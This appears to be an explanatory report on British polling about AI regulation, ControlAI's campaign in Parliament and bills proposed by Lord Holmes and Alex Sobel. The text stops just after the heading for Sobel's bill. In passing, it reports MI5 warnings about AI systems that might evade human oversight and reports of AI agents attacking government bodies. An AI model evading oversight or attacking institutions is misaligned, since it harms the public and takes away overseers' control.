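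Only a minority of Britons pick out AI when they compare it with other dangers, though more do than in the past. YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016 only 5% chose robots or AI, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a ten-point rise after the release of ChatGPT. In a poll for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, 59% saw AI as a risk to national security, according to MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025), but respondents did not have to say which risk was greatest.

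Fewer people think of AI when they aren't given a list of risks. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked UK adults to write down the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, about the same as natural disasters. In 2025, by contrast, 75% told YouGov that they were concerned about a threat to humanity. The difference is partly due to the later date, but probably more to YouGov bringing up AI first.

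## How far can these survey results be trusted?

The surveys are good evidence that most British adults want AI regulated, but a poor guide to exactly how many want a new regulator, because changing the question can shift the result by 30 percentage points.

### Why 89% and 58% can both be right

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 89% of people called independent regulation of AI important. In its joint survey a year earlier, only 58% picked an independent regulator as one of the bodies most responsible for safe use.

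The two surveys may differ because they asked different questions, though opinion could also have shifted in between. In the earlier survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% of respondents rated the power to stop harmful AI products as important, while 58% of the same respondents named an independent regulator as most responsible. At least 30% (88 − 58) therefore rated the power important without naming an independent regulator as most responsible.

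A respondent who holds OpenAI responsible for making ChatGPT safe, but wants an official body to be able to switch it off, will rate that power as important and tick the company on the list.

A rating scale tends to produce high figures because people judge one idea at a time and give up nothing by approving of it. Adding the "important" answers together also counts mild supporters the same as keen ones. The 89% includes everyone except respondents who said that independent regulation was unimportant or that they didn't know.

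The regulator had to compete with other options on the 2024 list, including international standards bodies, independent scientists and an oversight committee with citizen members. Someone who wanted independent oversight could choose one of those instead. In Northern Ireland 48% chose the citizen committee, compared with 30% in England, and people there were less likely to choose a regulator. Only 156 people from Northern Ireland took part, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the options drew on the same support. The 58% probably understates demand for independent oversight of some kind, and the 89% overstates demand for a new regulator.

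### How much of the gap is chance?

Very little. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the margin wide enough to catch the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples.

The 58% figure comes from 3,513 respondents, so its margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 3,513), or about 1.6 percentage points. If chance were the only source of error, the true figure would probably be between about 56% and 60%. The margin for the 89% figure, which comes from 1,928 respondents, is 1.4 points.

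The gap between the two figures is 31 points, with a margin of error of about two points (√(1.6² + 1.4²) = 2.1). Weighting makes the real margin larger, but even a margin of about four points would leave most of the gap unexplained. With a million respondents in each poll, sampling error would have almost vanished, but people would still have answered the two questions very differently.

### Do people just agree with the pollster?

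Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit called acquiescence. This matters here because so much AI polling asks people whether they agree or disagree. In 2023, for example, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries that asked how far people agreed that powerful AI should undergo testing.

A pollster can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by showing half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 80% agree that AI rules should be stricter and 40% agree that they should be looser, the total is 120%, so some of the agreement must come from acquiescence.

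The late-2025 poll allows a rough version of this test. Of Parker's respondents, 89% put safety before speed, while 38% wanted to keep up with other countries even if that meant lighter rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% agreed with both positions (89 + 38 − 100). A person could consistently want strict safety tests and less paperwork, but some of these people were probably just being agreeable.

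Another solution is to make people choose between two statements, as Stone (2026) did in *The UK AI Compass* for the research group Diffusion. 78% preferred giving the government powers to investigate, audit and if necessary halt risky AI systems, and 10% preferred trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily. In Parker's poll, 89% supported a similar power to halt harmful tools. The questions differ in other ways too, but the 11-point difference roughly indicates how much acquiescence adds to support, which is far too little to turn a minority into a majority.

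### The UK AI Compass

The Compass is the most useful British survey for testing how firm these opinions are, because it includes forced choices, political messages and a wording experiment. YouGov collected the answers online between 27 November and 19 December 2025.

Stone gives two sample sizes. YouGov interviewed 2,911 people, but those who preferred not to state their ethnicity or education received a weight of zero, so the published percentages are based on 2,774 people. The smaller number is the right one for judging the results.

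Even that number overstates the survey's precision. The formula above gives a maximum margin of 1.9 points for 2,774 people, but Stone reports 2.7, which is what a simple random sample of about 1,300 would have. The margin is larger because the survey deliberately included extra Black and Asian people and extra voters in marginal constituencies, and weighting them back to their share of the population reduces precision.

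#### The six trade-offs

Respondents chose between two statements on each of six subjects. The table shortens the statements and shows how far the more protective one led, in percentage points.

| Subject | Protective statement | Competing statement | Lead | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems | Britain should trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily | 68 | 11% |
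| American technology | Relying on it makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers | Relying on it keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 53 | 16% |
| Copyright | AI companies should need creators' permission and pay them | AI companies need lawful access to keep the UK competitive | 53 | 14% |
| Children | AI tools need tighter restrictions or a ban for children and teenagers | Children should be able to learn with AI tools despite some risks | 44 | 11% |
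| Digital identity | Government should not create a national digital ID | Government should make it easier to prove identity online | 16 | 14% |
| Health data | The NHS should not share records with private companies, even anonymised | The NHS should share anonymised data to help develop treatments | 7 | 11% |

The lead is largest where the competing statement is least attractive. Few people want to "trust leading AI companies", and the statement offers only innovation free of bureaucracy in return. On health data, the competing statement offers new treatments and better care, and the public splits 48% to 41%. The subjects also differ, so the wording can't explain the whole difference, but the pattern suggests that the majority for oversight would shrink if the competing statement offered a concrete benefit.

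The oversight question also had no option for people who wanted existing regulators to do more, or who wanted inspections without a power to halt anything. They had to pick one extreme or say they were unsure. The statement gave the powers to "the government", so the 78% doesn't measure support for an independent regulator.

#### The political messages

Stone also played people five short recordings. As they listened, they moved a dial between 0 and 100, starting at a neutral 50, to show how persuasive they found each moment, then gave an overall score at the end. A message about paying creators scored 75.4 overall. One proposing that AISI become independent by law, with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, scored 72.7. Protection for workers scored 72.2, keeping AI under human control in the long term 70.4, and an "agile" approach to innovation and growth 67.1.

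The regulator message did best when it reached its specific proposal. Stone divides the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI, and all six moved their dials up by 11 to 18 points in about 12 seconds. This is decent evidence that an independent regulator with real powers appeals to people who otherwise disagree about AI.

The message's persuasiveness score doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind about policy, because the score doesn't measure support. People also liked all five messages, and none of them argued against regulation. Even the message about growth proposed "clear risk-based rules". In a fair test, people would hear that a regulator might delay useful products or duplicate the work of existing bodies, and then be asked whether they still wanted one.

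#### Changing a few words

In the wording experiment, YouGov split respondents at random into three groups. The first rated how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. The second saw the same question with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" at the end, and the third saw it with "before China does". The share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 53% for the plain question, 63% for the version mentioning the United States and 55% for the one mentioning China.

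Each group had around 900 people, so a 10-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, but a two-point difference could easily be. The sample has too few Green voters to support Stone's argument that mentioning China backfires with them. Their support fell by eight points, but only about 6% of the sample recalled voting Green in 2024, or around 55 people in each group, and the margin of error on a difference between samples that small is at least 18 points.

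One of Stone's charts describes the question as being about strong laws to regulate AI instead of AI capabilities, but the endings make more sense if it was about capabilities. Either way, a few words moved the result by several times a typical poll's margin of error, so it is hard to accept Stone's claim that the demand for regulation "is not an artefact of how you ask the question".

Stone supports that claim with results from other surveys, which rise from 62% to 72% to 89%. The first two figures come from the question about comfort with AI, but the third comes from Parker's question about safety before speed, so the rise from 72% to 89% is not evidence of a trend.

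### Other reasons for caution

#### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have never thought about AI regulation before a pollster asks about it, and they may answer anyway. The best check is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. If many of them switch sides, the first answers were weak evidence of public opinion, even if the totals stay the same.

Stone asked the questions twice in one questionnaire, the second time after telling respondents how favourably people see AI companies. The lead for the protective side grew by four to ten points on the six trade-offs. Everyone saw the information, so the change could also have come from answering twice or from something else in the questionnaire.

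On a related question about human oversight of important decisions, opinion moved most among a group Stone calls the Uncertain Middle, the 11% of the public with the least settled views on AI. The lead for "important" over "not important" rose by 16 points in this group and by three to ten points in the others. This is what one would expect if people without firm opinions base their answers on cues in the questionnaire.

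In January 2025, 74% of people in ControlAI's poll supported giving AISI a basis in law and a regulator's powers. Late that year, 54% of Stone's respondents had no opinion of AISI. Many of the 74% must have been reacting to the pollster's description of an institute they barely knew.

Some people think of independent regulation themselves. In one of Stone's five focus groups, a retiree who didn't trust the government to regulate anything wanted it to "bring in experts and give them the power to act for us". The groups had 48 participants in total, so they cannot show how common this is.

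#### Low knowledge

Low knowledge is a different problem, since people can hold firm opinions about things they misunderstand. The global study *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of people don't feel they understand AI or when and how it is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that in Britain in 2024, only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits, yet 59% were concerned about this use.

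The regulation figures may depend on how well informed respondents are. The institute found that, for most uses of AI, people who had heard of a use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, even after accounting for age, income and education. More information might therefore reduce some fears. But people with degrees were more sceptical than others about most uses, and more likely to say that laws would reassure them.

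Stone's results also suggest that the majority isn't a product of ignorance. One of the six groups, the Pragmatic Sceptics, is well educated and 82% of its members have used AI, yet at least 94% of them want stronger laws. A stronger test would give a random half of the sample balanced information about regulation, or bring people together for a weekend to question experts, and compare their views with everyone else's.

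#### Missing costs

A respondent can approve of a safety rule without giving anything up for it. The obvious experiment is to tell randomly chosen respondents that the rule would delay new AI products by six months, tell the rest that the delay would be two years, and compare support in the two groups.

Parker's question about putting safety before speed comes closest to mentioning a drawback, and support stayed high. But its phrase "slows things down" is vague, and a respondent may picture a technology company missing a deadline. They might answer differently if the delay applied to software that detects cancer early, since the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 86% consider that use of AI beneficial.

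Another of Stone's questions gave the opposing side a better case. It asked whether the country should "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support businesses and engineers who drive growth. A majority still chose the first option, by 63.5% to 27.1%, but the margin was much smaller than the 85% to 10% for strong AI laws over trusting companies. The loaded reference to billionaires probably increased that majority, and people who dislike billionaires don't necessarily want an AI regulator.

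#### Campaign sponsors

Organisations that want regulation paid for many of the polls. A sponsor can influence a result by choosing the questions, or by choosing which answers to publicise and how to describe them. Readers can detect influence over the questions when a neutral body asks the same question and gets a different answer, and influence over the publicity by comparing the headline with the questionnaire.

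Some accounts of the survey results are inaccurate or incomplete. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a web page promoting Stone's results, says the 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers, but the statement they chose mentioned only the government. Parker says that "less than a quarter" disagreed with putting British AI companies first, which doesn't show how many agreed and how many had no view.

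Philanthropic donors funded the Compass, and Stone says they had no influence over its contents. But the Compass advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for regulation, including by presenting American technology billionaires as the "villain". This advice is a reason to read the survey questions before the conclusions, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

Evidence that sponsors distort the underlying direction of opinion is much weaker. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, and in September 2025 it argued against an all-encompassing AI bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*). Its own poll still found that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy. According to Stone, only 20% saw it as an opportunity, and a majority wanted government, not companies, to be mainly responsible for making AI safe.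 The Tony Blair Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagree more about what to do than about what the public thinks. The former used public distrust as a reason to strengthen existing regulators, and the latter used it as a reason for new law.

#### Online panels

If the volunteers on YouGov's panel are unusual in ways that weighting doesn't fix, comparing them with a randomly selected sample would reveal the problem.

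The Compass seems to include too many politically engaged people. Only 17% of its respondents said they hadn't voted in the 2024 general election, when turnout was about 60%. Among those who said they voted, around 40% recalled choosing Labour and 18% the Conservatives. The actual shares were 33.7% and 23.7%. Stone attributes the difference to faulty memory, which is common in polls taken long after an election, but a skewed sample could produce the same pattern. If politically active people are more supportive of AI rules, as Stone believes, the Compass would overstate support.

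The error is probably modest. The government's survey of randomly chosen addresses, which ran at the same time, found that 80% thought legislation was needed to make AI safer, while 85% supported stronger laws in the Compass. The Tony Blair Institute's poll also used a randomly recruited panel, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, with 3,727 UK adults according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Random samples also miss people, because many of those invited never reply, but such different methods would be unlikely to produce the same large error.

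### What predicts support for regulation?

People's views on regulation are related to their other opinions in a fairly sensible way, which would be unlikely if they were answering at random.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support it. Perceived risk and trust in government also predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems.

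In Germany, whether people wanted legal requirements for AI also depended strongly on which parties they favoured and whether they thought the EU's planned rules were too strict, too weak or about right. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict which others. The researchers decided in advance that politics could influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse, so the map can't prove what causes what.

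The same caution applies to the American results. Fear of AI may lead people to want regulation, but people who already dislike big business may both exaggerate the risks of AI and want it regulated. Respondents who tend to agree with whatever a survey states could also strengthen the link between fear and support for regulation, by agreeing both that AI is dangerous and that it needs rules.

British opinion fits the findings on risk and trust in companies better than the finding on trust in government. Stone found that 80% of people distrust the government's ability to control AI, yet 85% want stronger laws. These overall figures don't rule out that the minority who trust the government are the keenest on regulation, but in the group Stone calls the Alarmed Populists, 97% are concerned about AI, only 3% trust the government, and almost everyone wants stronger laws.

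Differences between ethnic groups also suggest that perceived risk matters more than trust in government. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of Stone's report, people from ethnic minorities are more likely than White British people to trust the government on AI (31% against 16%) but slightly less likely to support regulation (79% against 86%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if trust drove support. They are also much more likely to be excited about AI (30% against 17%).

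Low trust in government may also change which kind of regulation people want, since someone who distrusts both ministers and AI companies has good reason to prefer a body that answers to neither. Stone asked how favourably people saw various institutions, and independent regulators had the highest net score (favourable minus unfavourable answers), at plus 26 points. AISI scored minus eight, though mainly because so few people had an opinion, and AI companies scored minus 24.

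### Direction, size and intensity

The direction of opinion is the same in every comparison here. Majorities favour regulation whether the pollster uses a scale, a list or a forced choice, whether the sample is random or comes from an online panel, and whether the sponsor wants more AI law or less.

The surveys can only give a rough range for the level of public support. About 80% of adults probably want AI laws of some kind, since forced-choice questions and random samples both give figures near that. Support for a power to halt dangerous systems is similar, at least when the alternative is trusting the companies. Support for a dedicated independent regulator could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% upwards. A good estimate would need a question that asked people to choose between a new regulator, stronger existing regulators and a government department.

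The strength of public feeling is the least certain result. More than 75% of respondents in 2024 said the powers they rated were "very important", and 59% in the government's survey "strongly" agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. When Stone made people choose between two statements, 44% "strongly" preferred government powers over AI companies. The share with strong feelings may therefore be anywhere from under half to three-quarters, and people can express strong feelings in a survey about AI even though the issue has very low salience.

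Stone argues that supporters of regulation are also more politically active. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, while 45% of the group most favourable to AI companies had taken no political action. But those petitions could have been about anything, so they don't show that people would take action or change their vote over AI.

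## Who in the UK Parliament is campaigning for binding rules, and how?

ControlAI, the non-profit that commissioned the January 2025 YouGov poll, runs the largest campaign. More than 125 parliamentarians have signed its statement supporting binding rules on the most powerful AI, but as of May 2026 they included fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs. Since late 2025 the campaign has increasingly called for a ban on superintelligence, which fewer parliamentarians have endorsed.

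### How the campaign grew

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. The forum user lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, dates its first approaches to December 2024. A year later, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported it. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, put the figure at over 110 by January 2026, and lgonza counted 125 on 5 May. All these totals come from the campaign or people allied with it. Andrea Miotti is ControlAI's chief executive, and lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. But ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check the totals.

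The latest count is barely higher. In August 2026, ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125" UK supporters. That could include a few new supporters, but recruitment seems to have slowed while the campaign worked on a bill.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier, and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

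The letter's timing helped the campaign, because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the letter to that warning. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes growing pressure on ministers over the following weeks, amid reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada.

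ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, which ControlAI wants to restrain. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament.

### From a cold email to a draft bill

ControlAI's briefings start with an email to a parliamentarian who has usually never heard of the organisation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025) explains that she first looked for people with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others too. She kept writing to those who did not reply and asked those she met to introduce her to colleagues. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems,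 and some peers have no staff. Few offices have anyone who can research AI, so an offer to explain it has some value.

The briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The adviser begins with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and shows the parliamentarian its signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The parliamentarian therefore does not have to take a campaigner's word for the danger. The adviser then explains that developers train AI models on data instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot easily tell why a model behaves as it does.

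The next argument is that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe, just as engineers must show that a bridge will hold and drug companies that a medicine is safe. García Martínez writes that anyone who rejects this argument must think either that the rules for bridges and medicines are too strict or that AI is not similar enough to them. The second objection is the stronger one, because engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. A campaigner would answer that the lack of a test is a reason for more caution.

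The adviser also brings newspaper articles and poll results, including a YouGov finding that 79% of the public support creating a UK AI regulator. The adviser is thus using survey results to put pressure on Parliament, although García Martínez found that some politicians care about polls more than others.

At the end of the briefing, the adviser asks the parliamentarian to sign the statement. About one in three did so in the first months. lgonza puts the later rate at 48.5%, but the two rates may not be comparable because the later one excludes people who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, which suggests that the other signatories, nearly 50 people, signed by email or had already decided before their meeting.

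ControlAI then displays supporters' names on its website and encourages them to speak to journalists or in Parliament. By May 2026, its briefings had led to 20 public statements on the risk of extinction. It also offers the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails for each signature, so constituents' emails have contributed much less than the briefings, as one would expect on an issue with such low salience.

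The last step is action in Parliament, for which ControlAI offers ready-made material. It helped Sobel draft his March 2026 amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which 11 other MPs co-sponsored. It also wrote the bill he introduced in September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to speak briefly in favour of a new law. MLex notes that members often introduce bills without government backing to draw attention to an issue.

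Two supporters also secured debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. After the head of MI5 warned about systems that might evade human oversight, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked ministers how they would keep advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support. Both were short debates, which end without a vote.

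ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers, while the AI industry has far better access to ministers. lgonza found records of 314 meetings about AI between industry and ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from late 2024 to late 2025, and none with ControlAI. Such meetings are part of a minister's job and don't prove that the companies got what they wanted, but they do mean that the ministers who would have to write a frontier AI law hear much more from industry than from ControlAI.

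### Who has signed

In May 2026, the list ControlAI published with its *Campaign Statement* had 120 different names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza's total of 125 includes five more people from Westminster. The number of MPs was therefore between 44 and 49, or about 7% of the Commons.

The devolved members cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after lgonza's count, so some of their members may have since left office. lgonza says that ControlAI has signed up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords alone. The percentage seems to include devolved members among the signatories but not in the total.

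The table groups the MPs on the May list by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs who signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
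| Others, including Reform UK | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 650 | 44 | 7% |

The campaign is cross-party, but its support is uneven. In the five small parties with signatories, 15 of 20 MPs signed, compared with 29 of 604 (about 5%) in the three largest parties. Labour MPs make up more than half of the signatories, which matters because a Labour government is more likely to worry about its own backbenchers than about small parties such as Plaid Cymru. But several of these Labour MPs, such as the former shadow chancellor John McDonnell, are on the party's left and have often opposed its leaders, so ministers may find them easier to ignore.

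Comparing the signatories with all 650 MPs is slightly unfair, because ministers have to support government policy and can't be expected to sign. The law allows at most 95 ministers in the Commons, and excluding that many raises the share of MPs who signed to about 8%.

Supporters in the Lords are more senior. The peers on the list include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, Baroness Evans, a former leader of the House of Lords, and Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Rishi Sunak. They know how government works, and their support makes the campaign harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. However, they no longer have ministerial careers to protect and do not face voters. Camrose served in a government that chose not to pass a general AI law, and called for binding rules after leaving office.

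### From regulation to a ban

The statement refers to the risk of extinction and says superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security". Its only request is that the UK keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Compulsory testing or a licensing system would satisfy that request, and neither would necessarily stop a company from building superintelligence.

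ControlAI wanted more than that early on. In its January 2025 poll, it had asked about banning smarter-than-human AI, and Miotti's report on the campaign's first year describes preventing the development of superintelligence as the goal. The bill ControlAI offered MPs also changed. On the page with the May list, ControlAI invited MPs to champion "a surgical bill to regulate frontier AI systems", while the first listed purpose of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK.

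Events outside Parliament encouraged the change. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the supporters. That December LabourList, a Labour website, published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which combined the old demand for binding regulation with the new one for a prohibition. In September 2026 Time ran an article by Miotti headlined *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

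Some signatories did the same. Browne (2026) argued in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt wanted Britain to lead an international pause. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel supported his call for a ban by citing the coalition of 125 parliamentarians who wanted binding regulation.

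Others stopped short of this. According to City AM, Camrose has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, including tests and off switches. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who speaks for the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean large investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". Such a policy would still allow a company to build very powerful AI.

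Support for a ban also appears narrower than support for binding regulation. By May, 93 members of the Commons and Lords had signed the statement supporting binding regulation, while just over 70 signed the September letter calling for a ban. At least about 20 of the statement's supporters therefore did not sign the letter. Some may oppose a ban, and others may not have seen the request to sign. McDonnell, Butler, Lord Goldsmith and the former Northern Ireland first minister Baroness Foster signed both. The broadcaster and Liberal Democrat peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter but was not on the May list of the statement's supporters.

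ControlAI's website does not clearly distinguish support for binding regulation from support for a ban. Its August version listed 125 UK supporters below a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, so a reader could easily conclude that all 125 want a ban. The figure is good evidence only that they support binding regulation.

### Other campaigners

Many parliamentarians who want AI regulated are more concerned about existing harms. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who introduced the Lords bill for a single AI Authority, has done more than almost anyone in Parliament to promote a dedicated regulator, but he is not on ControlAI's May list.

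Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, signed ControlAI's statement, but is better known for her work on children's safety online and for leading attempts in the Lords in 2025 to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also signed the statement, helped found the all-party group on AI.

All-party groups are informal clubs for members interested in a subject, without the official powers of a select committee. Members of the AI group asked experts in January 2026 whether the UK should have an AI bill, according to CMS, a law firm on the group's advisory board. The witnesses included Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts that AI threatens human survival. A ControlAI briefing is unlikely to present that view with much sympathy.

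A separate open letter in February 2026 followed the discovery that people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images. The signatories call for legislation "focussed wholly on artificial intelligence" (TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks Parliament, 2026). They argued that planned rules covered apps made specifically for removing clothes from pictures but missed general tools like Grok. They also complained that it was unclear whether the AI Security Institute had assessed this risk before Grok's release.

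The Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill in September, within days of the letter to Burnham. These campaigns could help each other, since supporters of frontier rules could propose amendments to any AI bill, but they could also compete for limited parliamentary time. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, and a minister could respond to one group of campaigners with a law that does nothing for the other.

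### What a signature is worth

A sceptic would say that MPs risk little by signing. A Labour MP who signs the statement is only asking the government to keep a manifesto promise, and an opposition MP can embarrass ministers for breaking it. Neither has to vote against their party or find money for a regulator, and few voters care enough about AI to punish them. Most of those who sign after a meeting have also heard only a campaigner's side of the argument, on a subject they know little about.

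Fewer people support the campaign as it asks more of them. By May 2026 it had 125 signatures but only 20 public statements, and only 12 MPs, including Sobel, had signed the March amendment. The total is also modest compared with other campaigns. lgonza reports that 192 MPs have backed the Climate and Nature Bill since 2020 and 412 signed a parliamentary motion for what became the Climate Change Act.

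García Martínez accepts part of this criticism. She writes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she ignores compliments and counts only actions. She regards signing the statement as a real action because people had warned ControlAI that no politician would support such strong wording. Signatories may also have to explain to a journalist or constituent why they are worried about extinction, a conversation many would rather avoid. lgonza similarly considers signing the statement a bigger commitment than joining a parliamentary group or signing a motion.

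This is a fair reply to the claim that signatures mean nothing, but it doesn't show how anyone would vote. An MP can sincerely worry about superintelligence and still follow the party's instructions when the government opposes an amendment. The September letter is somewhat better evidence of commitment because its signatories backed a particular bill that was not government policy. A vote in which Labour MPs had to defy their party would be better evidence still.

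The signatures are also weak evidence of what the other 600 or so MPs think. About half of the MPs who accept a briefing go on to sign, but those who accept are probably more open to the message than those who never reply, so this doesn't show that half the Commons agrees. Debates also mainly attract members who already care about the subject. A confidential survey of a representative sample of MPs would be a better guide, especially with separate questions on an AI law, a new regulator, duties on frontier developers and a ban.

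Many MPs may not have a view on binding rules yet. García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech.

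## What rules have UK parliamentarians proposed?

Parliamentarians have introduced two bills. One, from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, would create a small body to co-ordinate existing regulators and put duties on almost every business that uses AI. The other, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would make developing superintelligence a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and would restrict some of the work frontier developers do today. Two parliamentary committees have since recommended wider regulation, but neither has drafted a bill.

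### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Holmes introduced his bill in November 2023, with no special rules for frontier AI. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* defines AI as technology that takes in data, processes it in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. That definition would cover the largest frontier model and could also cover a supermarket's stock-forecasting software.

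The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would require ministers to set up an AI Authority to check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. If a letting agent's software rejected tenants unfairly and no regulator thought the case was its job, the Authority could point out the gap, but the bill gives it no power to investigate the agent or withdraw the software. Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, told the Lords he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

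The Authority would also have little protection from ministers. After a consultation, a minister could change its functions or dissolve it, as long as both Houses approved.

Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer and would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems. Read literally, this would include a hairdresser with a booking chatbot on its website. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data they used and assure it that they had informed consent. A frontier developer that trains on billions of web pages could hardly ask every author, but the bill allows for implied consent, which could mean that authors who don't object are treated as consenting. The strictness of this rule would depend on the regulations ministers wrote.

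The bill also leaves penalties to ministers, who could set fines and create offences through regulations that Parliament approves.

The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and fell when Parliament closed for the general election later that month. Holmes introduced a new version with a very similar Authority in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*, but it stopped at its first reading. In a June 2026 speech that Westminster Brief reproduces, he was still asking the Lords for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" bill.

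Holmes's Authority is therefore weaker than the regulator many people seem to want, because it could not stop the use of a harmful AI product. Large majorities support giving a regulator that power.

### Sobel's ban on superintelligence

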